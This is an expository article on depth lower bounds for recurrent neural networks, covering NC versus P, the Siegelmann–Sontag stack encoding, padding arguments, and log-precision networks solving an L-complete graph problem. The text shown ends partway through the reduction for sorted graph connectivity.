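# Circuit depth lower bounds for recurrent networks: what the NC versus P conjecture does and does not rule out

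## What are recurrent networks, circuit depth and the NC versus P question?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time. It keeps a state, which is a list of numbers, and computes each new state from the previous state and the next element of the input. Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources they need, and one such resource is circuit depth. Depth is the number of operations that must run one after another when any number can run in parallel, so it is an idealised measure of parallel time. A depth lower bound for a recurrent network is a proof that no shallow circuit can compute what the network computes.

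The known bounds of this kind depend on unproved conjectures, chiefly that two classes of problems called NC and P differ. Roughly, P contains the problems that an ordinary sequential computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, and NC contains those that a reasonable amount of parallel hardware can solve in far fewer steps. Some recurrent networks solve problems that are as hard as anything in P. If NC and P differ, no circuit of reasonable size and small depth can replace those networks. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out this argument for current architectures, and the definitions below mostly follow that paper.

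### The recurrence

Write the input as $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the states as $h_1, \dots, h_n$, with a fixed starting state $h_0$. The network computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

with the same function $f$ at every step. Each state is a vector of $d$ numbers, and $d$ stays the same however long the input is. Merrill and colleagues allow $f$ to be any fixed combination of additions, multiplications, maxima, exponentials and square roots. A simple case is the ReLU RNN, where $h_t = \max\{A h_{t-1} + B x_t, 0\}$. Here $A$ and $B$ are matrices that training has set, and the maximum replaces every negative entry with zero.

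That maximum makes the new state a nonlinear function of the old one, so the ReLU RNN is a nonlinear RNN, like the classical recurrent networks of the 1990s. In a linear RNN the update is $h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$, where the matrix $A(x_t)$ and the added term $b(x_t)$ may depend on the current input in complicated ways but not on the state. Many recent designs use linear updates because they let hardware process long sequences in parallel.

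The trouble with the general recurrence shows up as soon as one writes out a few steps. The third state is

$$h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3),$$

and the obvious way to evaluate it is from the inside out. Nobody can start on the outermost $f$ before the middle one has finished, and the middle one waits for the innermost. For $n$ inputs this takes $n$ steps in a row. Having the whole input available at the start doesn't help, since what is missing at step $t$ is $h_{t-1}$.

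But the obvious way to compute something may not be the only way. For example, a recurrence can compute the parity of eight bits (whether the number of ones is odd) with a one-bit state. It starts with the first bit and combines the state with each later bit by XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. (A ReLU network can do this too, because the XOR of bits $a$ and $b$ is $\max(a-b,0)+\max(b-a,0)$.) The recurrence takes seven steps in a row.

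The same operations can also be arranged as a tournament. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, a first layer of four XOR gates combines neighbours and gives 1, 0, 0, 1. A second layer of two gates gives 1, 1, and a final gate gives 0, which is correct because the input has four ones, an even number. Both arrangements use seven XORs, but the tournament needs only three layers. For a million bits, the first arrangement takes 999,999 steps and the tournament takes 20 layers.

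The rearrangement works because XOR is associative, so the grouping of the terms doesn't affect the result. An arbitrary $f$ may not be associative. Still, the example shows that the shape of a formula isn't enough to establish a lower bound. To prove that a recurrence is inherently sequential, one has to rule out every other way of getting the same answer, including ways that have nothing to do with the recurrence.

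### Circuits, and families of circuits

A Boolean circuit is a collection of gates connected by wires without loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT of the bits on its incoming wires, and a designated gate produces the output. The circuit's size is its number of gates, an idealised measure of hardware. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. A gate's fan-in is the number of wires entering it.

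If XOR isn't available as a gate, one can build it as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which uses four gates and has depth three. The parity tournament then has 28 gates and depth nine. Complexity theory studies how size and depth grow with $n$ and ignores constant factors like these. The notation $O(\log n)$ means "at most some constant times $\log n$".

The depth a circuit needs depends on its fan-in, the number of input wires each gate can accept. With two-input gates, an output at depth $k$ can depend on at most $2^k$ input bits, so any function that depends on all $n$ of its inputs needs depth at least $\log_2 n$. For example, computing the parity of eight bits takes at least three layers, which XOR gates achieve. Most problems of interest therefore need at least logarithmic depth. If gates can accept any number of wires, this lower bound no longer applies, and some useful functions need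 only constant depth. Merrill and colleagues focus on two-input gates because they consider these closer to real hardware.

A single circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a circuit family $C_1, C_2, C_3, \dots$, with one circuit for each length. Suppose $C_n$ ignores its input and outputs 1 exactly if the $n$-th computer program in some fixed list eventually halts. Each circuit is trivial, but the family solves a problem that no algorithm can solve. To exclude such cases, theorists require uniformity, meaning that one short rule generates every circuit in the family. A common version requires a program that prints $C_n$ using only $O(\log n)$ bits of working memory. Merrill and colleagues use a stricter version, in which a fixed first-order formula describes which gates connect to which.

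An RNN converts easily into a uniform circuit family. Merrill and colleagues cite a lemma of David Chiang which implies that two-input gates can compute one application of $f$ in depth $O(\log n)$, provided that the numbers have at most polynomially many bits. Connecting $n$ copies of that circuit in sequence gives a circuit of polynomial size and depth $O(n \log n)$. The size and the depth of each step are both small enough for NC, and nearly all of the total depth comes from the chaining. To decide a yes-or-no question, the network takes a weighted sum of its final outputs and answers yes if the sum is positive, which adds very little depth.

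### The classes between constant depth and polynomial time

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources that suffice to solve them. "Polynomial" means at most $n^c$ for some constant $c$, and "polylogarithmic" means at most a constant times $\log^k n$ for some constant $k$. All circuit families are uniform throughout.

| Class | What suffices to solve its problems | A problem in the class |
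| --- | --- | --- |
| $\mathrm{TC}^0$ | polynomial size, constant depth, gates that may take the majority of many inputs | parity |
| $\mathrm{NC}^1$ | polynomial size, two-input gates, depth $O(\log n)$ | running a fixed finite automaton |
| L | $O(\log n)$ bits of working memory on a sequential computer | following a path in a graph where each node has at most one way out |
| $\mathrm{NC}^2$ | polynomial size, two-input gates, depth $O(\log^2 n)$ | finding out whether any path joins two nodes of a graph |
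| NC | polynomial size, two-input gates, polylogarithmic depth | everything above |
| P | polynomially many steps on a sequential computer | computing the output of a given circuit |

In general $\mathrm{NC}^k$ is the class for depth $O(\log^k n)$, and NC is the union over all $k$. The classes form a chain:

$$\mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{L} \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^2 \subseteq \mathrm{NC} \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

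The first inclusion holds because a shallow tree of two-input gates, of depth $O(\log n)$, can replace a majority gate, and a constant number of such trees in a row still has depth $O(\log n)$. For the second, a sequential computer can evaluate a circuit of logarithmic depth by walking back from the output gate. It only has to remember its current route and the partial results along it, which takes a bit or two per layer. (It can't store the circuit in so little memory, but uniformity lets it regenerate any piece of the wiring when needed.)

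The inclusion of L in $\mathrm{NC}^2$ is the least obvious, and its proof uses a general method for shortening sequential computations. A machine with $O(\log n)$ bits of memory has only polynomially many possible configurations, where a configuration records the contents of the memory and the position in the input. A polynomial-size circuit can therefore hold a table that lists the next configuration for each one. Looking up each entry of the table in the table itself gives a new table of where the machine is after two steps. Each repetition doubles the number of steps, so $O(\log n)$ rounds cover the whole computation. Each round selects among polynomially many entries, which takes depth $O(\log n)$ with two-input gates, so the total depth is $O(\log^2 n)$. The method works only if the table is small, and a machine with $n$ bits of memory has at least $2^n$ configurations, too many for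 a polynomial-size table.

$\mathrm{NC}^2$ lies in NC by definition. NC lies in P because a sequential computer can construct the circuit and evaluate its polynomially many gates one at a time. Merrill and colleagues add a few more classes to the chain, including $\mathrm{PNC}^1$, which lies between $\mathrm{NC}^1$ and L and best describes what linear RNNs can compute.

Merrill and colleagues consider inputs of 64 thousand to one million tokens, the lengths at which developers now often train language models. At these lengths $\log_2 n$ is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400. They regard the extra factor of 16 to 20 in going from $\log n$ to $\log^2 n$ depth as a serious loss, and count only logarithmic depth as efficiently parallelisable. NC includes much larger depths, up to any fixed power of the logarithm. For a million tokens, $\log^5 n$ is already about 3.2 million, which is more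 than $n$. Membership in NC limits how fast depth grows with $n$, but may not give a useful bound at any particular length.

Nobody has proved that any inclusion in the chain is strict. All six classes could be equal, in which case constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve every problem in P. Hardly any complexity theorist believes this, and most expect NC to be smaller than P. The question also remains open after a year in which AI systems settled many old problems in nearby areas. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an internal OpenAI model, includes a proof that random coin flips add nothing to the power of machines with logarithmic memory (L = RL = BPL). That result shows that three classes are equal, but none of the catalogue's 40 families of theoretical computer science results separates two classes in the chain.

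In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that two complexity classes, VP and VNP, are different. Both classes concern algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers. VP contains the polynomials of moderate degree that such circuits of polynomial size can compute, and VNP is a larger class built from exponentially long sums of polynomials in VP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the proof the year's most important complexity result so far, but wrote that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

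Fortnow's post also mentions an older result that theorists can convert every polynomial-size circuit for a polynomial in VP into one of depth $O(\log^2 n)$. The conversion depends on VP's limit on degree. A recurrence that squares its state $n$ times produces a polynomial of degree $2^n$, which is outside VP. A similar uniform conversion for all polynomial-size Boolean circuits would put P inside $\mathrm{NC}^2$ and so prove that NC equals P, which few expect.

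### Reductions and the circuit value problem

NC versus P looks like a question about infinitely many problems at once. Completeness turns it into a question about one.

A reduction from problem A to problem B translates every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so anyone who can solve B can also solve A. The translation has to be very simple, because otherwise it could solve the instance of A itself and then output a fixed instance of B with the same answer. Merrill and colleagues use first-order reductions, which circuits of constant depth and unlimited fan-in can compute, as can circuits of depth $O(\log n)$ with two-input gates. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it.

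The standard complete problem for P is the circuit value problem, which Richard Ladner introduced in 1975. Given a description of a circuit and an input for it, the task is to find the circuit's output. For example, if the gates are $g_1 = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$, $g_2 = \text{NOT } x_3$ and $g_3 = g_1 \text{ OR } g_2$, and the input is 1, 0, 1, then $g_1 = 0$, $g_2 = 0$ and the output $g_3$ is 0. Evaluating the gates in order always finds the output in polynomial time, so the problem is in P.

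Every other problem in P reduces to the circuit value problem because a circuit can reproduce a polynomial-time computation step by step. Any problem in P can be solved in $n^c$ steps, for some constant $c$, by a machine whose head moves along a tape and rewrites one cell at a time. The history of the computation forms a table in which row $t$ shows the whole tape and the head's position after $t$ steps. The head moves by at most one cell per step, so each entry depends only on three entries in the row above, always by the same rule. A small fixed group of gates implements that rule. Copies of this group, arranged in a grid of $n^c$ rows of about $n^c$ cells, form a circuit that outputs the machine's answer. The grid is regular enough for a first-order reduction to produce it and attach the original input.

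A polylogarithmic-depth circuit that solves the circuit value problem would have to evaluate any such grid in far fewer layers than the grid has. The solver receives the deep circuit as data and may use any shortcut that works for all such circuits. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of circuit. If each gate's output feeds only one other gate, the circuit is a formula, and Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that evaluating formulas is in $\mathrm{NC}^1$. The hard cases are circuits in which many later gates reuse the same intermediate result.

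Suppose now that someone did find uniform circuits of polynomial size and depth $O(\log^k m)$ for circuit value instances of length $m$, for some $k \geq 1$. Take any problem in P and an input of length $n$. The translation produces an instance of length at most $n^c$, where $c$ depends on the problem. Solving that instance takes depth

$$O(\log^k(n^c)) = O(c^k \log^k n) = O(\log^k n),$$

since $c$ is a constant, and the translation adds only $O(\log n)$. The chosen problem is therefore in $\mathrm{NC}^k$. Because the choice was arbitrary, all of P is in NC.

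The calculation also shows the stronger result that if NC equals P, then both equal $\mathrm{NC}^k$ for one fixed $k$. The exponent $c$ varies between problems and has no upper limit, but the logarithm turns it into a constant factor. The exponent $k$ depends only on the circuit value solver, so it is the same for every problem. If NC and P differ, then neither the circuit value problem nor any other P-complete problem has uniform circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth.

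### How many bits the numbers have

Circuits work on bits, so applying these classes to an RNN requires specifying how many bits its numbers can use. Merrill and colleagues define a network's precision as the largest number of bits in any of its intermediate values, over all inputs of length $n$. A network has log precision if this is $O(\log n)$ and polynomial precision if it is at most $n^c$ for some constant $c$. Log precision is about the number of bits needed to count the inputs so far or store a position in the sequence, roughly 20 bits for a million tokens.

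Real networks store numbers in 16 or 32 bits whatever the length of the input, but we let the number of bits grow because the classes above describe growth with $n$, and in that setting a fixed number of bits makes the question trivial. If each of the $d$ numbers in the state has $p$ bits, there are at most $2^{dp}$ different states, and the network is a finite automaton. Each input element then acts as a table that sends old states to new ones, and a tournament of the same shape as the one for parity can combine these tables in depth $O(\log n)$. Every such network would therefore be in $\mathrm{NC}^1$. But the constant factors would be enormous. With $d = 1000$ and $p = 16$, each table has $2^{16000}$ entries, more than any hardware could store, so nobody could build the circuit that makes the network count as shallow.

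Without a limit on precision, a network's state can grow too large to write down in polynomial time. The recurrence $h_t = h_{t-1}^2$ with $h_0 = 2$ doubles the number of bits at each step, and after 100 steps writing down the state exactly takes more than $10^{30}$ bits. A network that computes this exactly does more than a polynomial amount of work, even though it performs only one multiplication per input. Merrill and colleagues write that networks over the rational numbers have at most polynomial precision by definition. That is true of ReLU updates, where each step adds only a constant number of bits, but their definition of $f$ also allows the squaring recurrence, for which polynomial precision holds only if the state is rounded.

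Because of rounding, $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ slightly in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so a parallel method that regroups a sum may not compute exactly the same function as the sequential network. Merrill and colleagues avoid this by requiring arithmetic in which regrouping does not change the result. Exact rational arithmetic meets this requirement.

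## Why would NC equal P if every recurrent network had a shallow circuit?

A shallow circuit for one particular recurrent network would be enough to make NC equal P. Merrill and colleagues prove that a nonlinear RNN can solve a P-complete problem. If this network had polynomial-size circuits of polylogarithmic depth, every problem in P would be in NC, just as if the circuit value problem had such circuits.

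Most of the proof consists of building the network. Its weights and the number of entries in its state must be the same for every input length, but it has to carry out computations that need more memory as the input grows. Merrill and colleagues take the idea from Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, who showed in the early 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines, the machines with a tape and a moving head from the previous section.

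### Storing a stack in one number

A tape can hold any number of symbols, but the network's state has only $d$ numbers, so at least one of them has to store many symbols in its digits. The code used to store them greatly affects the simulation's speed. *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) uses a unary code, which makes the network exponentially slower than the machine it simulates. Such a network can still compute anything computable, but it doesn't help with questions about P. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) gives a code that lets the network simulate each machine step in a constant number of its own steps.

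A Turing machine's tape can be split at the head into two stacks. The symbols to the left of the head form one stack and those to the right form the other, each with the symbol nearest the head on top. A stack is a list that can be read and changed only at its top, where pushing adds a symbol and popping removes one. The machine's finite control holds the symbol under the head. To write a symbol and move right, the machine pushes the new symbol onto the left stack and pops the next one off the right stack into the finite control. To move left, it does the same with the stacks swapped. Two stacks and a finite control can therefore do whatever a Turing machine does.

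Each stack becomes a single number between 0 and 1. Siegelmann and Sontag write a bit $b$ as the base-4 digit $2b+1$, so that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 3. A stack with bits $b_1, \dots, b_k$, listed from the top, becomes

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2b_i+1}{4^i},$$

and the empty stack is 0. For example, the stack with 1 on top of 0 is $3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16$. The table shows how to operate on it, where $\mathrm{clip}(z)$ replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

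| Operation | Formula | Result for $s = 13/16$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| read the top bit | $\mathrm{clip}(4s-2)$ | $\mathrm{clip}(5/4) = 1$ |
| check that the stack isn't empty | $\mathrm{clip}(4s)$ | $\mathrm{clip}(13/4) = 1$ |
| pop the top bit $b$ | $4s-(2b+1)$ | $1/4$, the stack that holds only 0 |
| push 0 | $s/4+1/4$ | $29/64$, with digits 1, 3, 1 |
| push 1 | $s/4+3/4$ | $61/64$, with digits 3, 3, 1 |

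Suppose the left stack has value 13/16, the symbol under the head is 0, and the right stack holds a single 0, so its value is 1/4. If the machine writes 1 and moves right, the left stack's value becomes 61/64, the head reads 0, and the right stack's value becomes $4 \cdot 1/4 - 1 = 0$, so it is empty.

The network can read the top bit of a stack because the digits 0 and 2 never occur in the stack's encoding $s$. If the top bit is 0, $s$ is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2. If the top bit is 1, $s$ is at least 3/4 and less than 1. So $4s-2$ is negative when the top bit is 0 and at least 1 when the top bit is 1, and clipping it gives exactly the top bit, however deep the stack is.

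Ordinary binary leaves no such gap, and Siegelmann and Sontag note that it would not allow such simple operations. The proof by Merrill and colleagues uses base 2, so the step that reads the top bit of the stack fails. In their code the empty stack is 1 and pushing a bit $v$ turns $s$ into $v + s/2$, so a non-empty stack has 1 on top exactly if $s \geq 1$. A 0 on top of ten 1s gives $1 - 1/2048$, a 1 on top of ten 0s gives $1 + 1/2048$, and deeper stacks can come closer still. A ReLU network with fixed weights computes a continuous function with a fixed maximum slope, so its output can't go from 0 to 1 across a gap that keeps shrinking. Siegelmann and Sontag's base-4 code repairs this step, and the rest of the proof still holds.

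### One machine step in one network step

Pushing or popping a known bit is a linear operation on $s$. The network's update is nonlinear because the machine's next action depends on the tops of its stacks. At each step the network has to read them, look up the action in the machine's table of rules, and apply it.

For reading, two ReLU units are enough to clip a number, since

$$\mathrm{clip}(z) = \max(z,0) - \max(z-1,0).$$

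This is a case of a general method in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of exact constructions from which Merrill and colleagues take most of their components. A ReLU layer can reproduce any continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable with finitely many pieces, using one unit for each point where the slope changes.

The lookup works because the table of rules is finite. Each row lists a state of the machine, an input symbol and a reading for each stack, together with the new state and the operation for each stack. The network has one detector unit per row. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are bits that show whether the row's $k$ conditions hold, the detector computes

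$$\max(x_1 + \dots + x_k - (k-1),\, 0),$$

which is 1 if they all hold and 0 otherwise. Exactly one row applies at a time, so adding up the right detectors gives the machine's new state and one control bit for each possible stack operation. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, describes software that turns a machine's rules into network weights along these lines, without any training. One of its examples checks whether brackets balance, with the unread input on one stack and the unmatched opening brackets on the other.

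Applying the action seems to need multiplication. The network has to multiply each candidate for the new stack by a control bit, which is 1 for the chosen operation and 0 for the others. Jordan Pollack, who had earlier designed a universal network with such products, conjectured that they were necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that they aren't. If $r$ is a bit and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1, then

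$$r\,q = \max(q + r - 1,\, 0),$$

because the right-hand side is $q$ when $r = 1$ and zero when $r = 0$. The network computes all four candidates (the unchanged stack, the stack with 0 pushed, with 1 pushed, and with its top popped), turns three of them into zero this way, and adds up the results. For the stack 13/16 the candidates are 13/16, 29/64, 61/64 and 1/4. If the rule calls for a pop, the first three become zero and the sum is 1/4.

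Reading, looking up and applying take three layers of ReLU units. Merrill and colleagues put all three layers inside the function $f$, so their network makes one machine step per token. They call it a one-layer network because it has one recurrent layer, although $f$ has several layers. In Siegelmann and Sontag's 1992 network, each unit computes only one clipped sum per time step, and a machine step takes four time steps. They later reduced this to one, according to *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). They estimated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal network, which can run any Turing machine described in its input.

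The network has few units, but the numbers they store get long. Each push divides the stack's value by 4, so a stack of $n$ bits is a fraction with denominator $4^n$ and takes about $2n$ bits to store exactly. A computation of $T$ steps that starts with empty stacks never needs more than about $2T$ bits per number. That is polynomial precision if $T$ is polynomial, but an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number can hold only about 26 stacked bits.

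### Supplying enough steps

Siegelmann and Sontag's network can run for as long as the simulated machine needs. After reading its input, it keeps computing until a special unit signals that the answer is ready. They describe the simulation as taking linear time. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that this means linear in the Turing machine's running time. A deep learning RNN takes one step per token and stops after the last one. With $n$ tokens it can simulate $n$ machine steps, but a problem in P may need $n^3$ steps or more.

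Merrill and colleagues' Theorem 1 holds for machines with several stacks that make one step per input token. For each such machine, there is a one-layer RNN that recognises the same language (the set of inputs that get the answer yes). The theorem is worded to cover any machine with several stacks, but the proof in the paper's appendix covers only those that make one step per token. The broader claim can't be right, because some multi-stack machines recognise languages outside P, and the same paper shows that every polynomial-precision RNN stays inside P.

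To get from there to a P-complete problem, the proof makes the input longer. Take any P-complete language $L$ and a machine that decides it in at most $m^c$ steps on inputs of length $m$. Now attach $m^c$ blank symbols, written $\square$, to each input $w$:

$$L' = \{\, w\,\square^{|w|^c} : w \in L \,\}$$

The blanks carry no information, but each one is a token, so it gives the network another step. The network pushes the symbols of $w$ onto a stack as they arrive, then runs the machine while it reads the blanks. For example, let $L$ be the circuit value problem, and suppose the machine evaluates a circuit description of $m$ symbols in at most $m^3$ steps. A description of 1,000 symbols then comes with a billion blanks, which give the network a billion steps to evaluate the circuit.

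To recognise exactly this language, the network would also have to check the number of blanks, a step Merrill and colleagues don't discuss. A machine with extra stacks could count the blanks while it works, but it's easier to avoid counting by changing the language slightly, so that it contains $w$ followed by $j$ blanks whenever the machine accepts $w$ within $j$ steps.

This padded problem is still P-complete. It is in P because a sequential computer can simulate the machine for $j$ steps. Every problem in P reduces to it because one can translate an instance into an instance of $L$ and then attach $m^c$ blanks. The number of blanks depends only on the length of the instance, so a circuit can include them as constants without adding depth.

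Adding blanks to the input turns a slow problem into one that takes a single step per token. Enough blanks would also make the problem easy to parallelise. If the input had $2^m$ blanks, its total length $n$ would exceed $2^m$, so $m$ would be less than $\log_2 n$. The machine's $m^c$ steps would then number fewer than $\log_2^c n$, and a circuit of polylogarithmic depth could carry them out one after another.

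With only $m^c$ blanks, the padded length is $n = m + m^c \leq 2m^c$, so $\log_2 n \leq c \log_2 m + 1$. For the circuit description of 1,000 symbols, padding with $c = 3$ raises the logarithm from about 10 to about 30, and its square from about 100 to about 900. As in the calculation for reductions, the power $c$ contributes only a constant factor, so depth $O(\log^k n)$ is also depth $O(\log^k m)$. A circuit of size polynomial in $n$ also has size polynomial in $m$. A shallow circuit for the padded problem therefore gives a shallow circuit for $L$.

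Padding also extends the result to the plain ReLU RNN, although Merrill and colleagues state it only for networks with several layers inside $f$. Two ReLU units can replace each clipped unit in Siegelmann and Sontag's 1992 design. The resulting network needs four tokens for each machine step, so the input needs about four times as many blanks.

### The depth bound

The finished network, $R$, solves a P-complete problem. If $R$ had uniform circuits of polynomial size and depth $O(\log^k n)$ for some $k \geq 1$, all of P would be in $\mathrm{NC}^k$.

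Merrill and colleagues' Corollary 3 is the contrapositive. If NC differs from P, some nonlinear RNN recognises a language that no uniform polynomial-size circuit family of depth $O(\log^k n)$ recognises for any $k$.

Under the corollary, the single network $R$ needs more than $\log^k n$ depth for every $k$. This is stronger than having a different network for each $k$, one that needs more than $\log^2 n$ depth, another that needs more than $\log^3 n$, and so on. Each of those networks could still have circuits of polylogarithmic depth with a larger exponent.

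A circuit simulates $R$ if it gives the same yes-or-no answer on every input. It doesn't have to compute $R$'s states or resemble the recurrence. The bound therefore covers rearrangements like the tournament for parity, as well as methods nobody has thought of yet. But the bound is for a specially built network, and it doesn't rule out circuits of depth $\sqrt{n}$, for instance.

People often discount results about the Turing completeness of recurrent networks as unrealistic. Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, write that these results rely on impractical assumptions, "namely infinite precision or unbounded computation time". The depth bound needs neither, because $R$ takes one step per token and each number in its state needs at most about two bits per input token. This precision is still far from realistic, since an input of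 a million tokens could require numbers with two million bits.

### Circuits built separately for each length

The proof concerns first-order uniform circuits, and its reductions are also first-order. If a first-order formula described shallow circuits for $R$, combining it with the reduction from any problem in P to $R$ would give uniform shallow circuits for that problem.

But if someone found a shallow circuit for $R$ at each length by a separate search, with no common rule generating the circuits, the same argument would put P inside non-uniform NC, which is defined like NC but without the uniformity condition. As far as anyone knows, this could be true even if NC differs from P, because every problem in P might have shallow circuits that no simple rule can generate.

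A similar distinction applies to the networks. $R$ has rational weights, so a single finite description covers inputs of every length. Siegelmann and Sontag remark that unrolling such a network over time gives "super-uniform" circuits, with basically the same weights at every level. If a weight can be any real number, its infinitely many digits can store different information for each input length. *Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) connects networks with real weights to non-uniform circuits.

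Ruling out circuits for $R$ that are built separately for each input length requires the assumption that non-uniform NC doesn't contain P. This assumption implies that NC differs from P, because every uniform family is also a non-uniform one, but nobody has proved the converse. Under the stronger assumption, the same proof shows that $R$ has no polynomial-size circuits of polylogarithmic depth, uniform or not. This version is closer to the situation of an engineer who designs hardware for one maximum input length and doesn't care whether the design follows a general rule. But both versions of the bound describe growth with $n$, so neither excludes an unusually shallow circuit at one particular length.

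## What happens when the network's numbers have few bits?

The depth bound for $R$ depends on its long numbers. $R$ stores each stack as a single number that gains about two bits with every push, so the state can hold the whole history of a computation. This construction fails if the numbers have only $O(\log n)$ bits. No other network with such short numbers can replace $R$ unless P equals L, because a sequential computer can simulate such a network with $O(\log n)$ bits of memory.

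### Log precision puts the network in L

To run a log-precision network, a sequential machine stores the current state, which is $d$ numbers of $O(\log n)$ bits, and its position in the input, which takes $\log_2 n$ bits. It reads the next token, computes the new state with $O(\log n)$ bits of scratch space, and overwrites the old state. For a million tokens and a state of three 20-bit numbers, state and position together take 80 bits. More generally, Merrill and colleagues prove that if the numbers have $s$ bits, where $s$ is at most polynomial in $n$, the machine needs $O(\max\{s, \log n\})$ bits of memory and polynomial time.

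Log-precision networks are in L. Since L lies in $\mathrm{NC}^2$, they have polynomial-size circuits of depth $O(\log^2 n)$, whether or not NC equals P.

The two logarithms come from the table of configurations used to prove that L is in $\mathrm{NC}^2$. The circuit repeatedly doubles the number of steps the table covers. It needs $O(\log n)$ doublings, each of depth $O(\log n)$ with two-input gates. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, lets an OR gate take any number of inputs, so each doubling has constant depth and the total depth is $O(\log n)$.

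The circuits are polynomial in size but large. The 80 bits in the example allow $2^{80}$ configurations, so for $n = 2^{20}$ the table has $2^{80} = n^4$ entries.

### An L-complete problem that one pass can solve

This upper bound leaves open whether log-precision networks need the second logarithm. Merrill and colleagues show that some do, under an assumption about L instead of the one about NC and P. Their proof uses a log-precision network that solves an L-complete problem.

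The table of configurations can be drawn as a graph with at most one edge out of each configuration, and every problem in L reduces to following a path in such a graph. This suggests using path-following as the problem, but a recurrent network that reads the edges in arbitrary order would have trouble with it, because the edge it needs next may have come earlier in the input. Merrill and colleagues therefore sort the edges. In *sorted deterministic graph connectivity*, the input consists of a source node $s$, a list of edges $(i_1, j_1), \dots, (i_m, j_m)$ with $i_1 < i_2 < \dots < i_m$, and a target node $t$. The task is to decide whether a path leads from $s$ to $t$.

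Solving this in one pass takes two further conditions, which Merrill and colleagues don't include in the definition but which hold for the instances their proof needs. Every edge has to satisfy $j \geq i$, and the target must have no outgoing edge. The network then only has to remember how far along the path it has come. It starts with $S_0 = s$ and updates

$$S_k = \begin{cases} j_k & \text{if } S_{k-1} = i_k, \\ S_{k-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

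With $s = 1$, $t = 6$ and the edges (1,3), (2,5), (3,4), (4,6) and (7,8), the value of $S$ starts at 1 and becomes 3, 3, 4, 6 and 6, so the answer is yes. The target can't have an outgoing edge because $S$ could move past it. If the target were 4, for example, $S$ would reach 4 and then move to 6, and the network would wrongly answer no.

### Comparing node numbers with counters

A token comes from a finite vocabulary, so a single token can't represent every possible node number. Merrill and colleagues write the numbers in unary, with five zeros for node 5 and separators between numbers. The five-edge example becomes 50 zeros and 11 separators.

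To compare numbers written this way they use a counter machine, which is a finite automaton with a fixed number of integer counters. For each token it checks which counters are zero, moves to a new automaton state, and changes each counter by at most 1. (Their version can also reset a counter to zero.)

The machine for graph connectivity needs two counters, $S$ and $I$, and $I$ is zero at the start of each edge. For each of the $i$ zeros of the edge's start node, the machine subtracts 1 from $S$ and adds 1 to $I$. At the separator, $S$ is zero exactly if the path had arrived at node $i$. In that case, the machine adds 1 to $S$ for each of the next $j$ zeros, so $S$ ends up as $j$. Otherwise, it adds 1 to $S$ only while $I$ is above zero, which restores the old value of $S$. In both cases, $I$ falls by 1 per zero until it reaches zero, which happens by the end of the $j$ zeros because $j \geq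 i$.

| Edge | $S$ before the edge | $S$ after the start node | $S$ after the end node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,3) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (2,5) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (3,4) | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| (4,6) | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| (7,8) | 6 | −1 | 6 |

Finally the machine subtracts the six zeros of the target from $S$, gets 0, and answers yes.

A ReLU network can copy each of these steps. For an integer $c$, the expression

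$$\max(1 - \max(c,0) - \max(-c,0),\, 0)$$

is 1 if $c$ is zero and 0 otherwise. The nearest integers to zero are always a full unit away, so this test doesn't have the problem of the base-2 stacks, whose gap keeps shrinking. Detector units like those for the stack machine then look up the new automaton state and the change to each counter.

One detail of the published proof needs repair. After a match, Merrill and colleagues reset $I$ to zero in a single step. A ReLU network with fixed weights can't do this for arbitrarily large $I$, because changing one control bit would have to change the output by an unbounded amount. Counting $I$ down, as above, avoids the reset.

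Each counter changes by at most 1 per token, so after $n$ tokens it is between $-n$ and $n$. Storing it takes about $\log_2 n$ bits plus a sign bit, or 21 bits for a million tokens. The network therefore has log precision, and it needs no rounding because it works only with integers.

### Sorting a graph by copying it

Merrill and colleagues prove that the sorted problem is also L-complete, even though it looks easier than the original. The path 1 → 3 → 2 → 4, for instance, has the edges (1,3), (2,4) and (3,2) when sorted by start node. A single pass over this list moves from 1 to 3 and then to 2, but it can't reach 4 because it has already read the edge (2,4).

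The solution is to make a copy of all the nodes for each step of the path. In a graph with $v$ nodes and $m$ edges, node $i$ in copy $h$ gets the number $i + hv$, where $h$ runs from 0 to $m$. Each edge $(i,j)$ of the original graph becomes a set of edges that lead from $i$ in one copy to $j$ in the next. In the example $v = 4$, and the path becomes 1 → 7 → 10 → 16. Every edge now leads to a higher number, so nothing the network needs has gone by. The target may turn up in any copy, so the reduction also adds a final node, 17, with an edge to it from each copy of the target. (Merrill and colleagues give the final node the number $vm+1$, which already belongs to a copy of node 1. It has to come after all the copies.)

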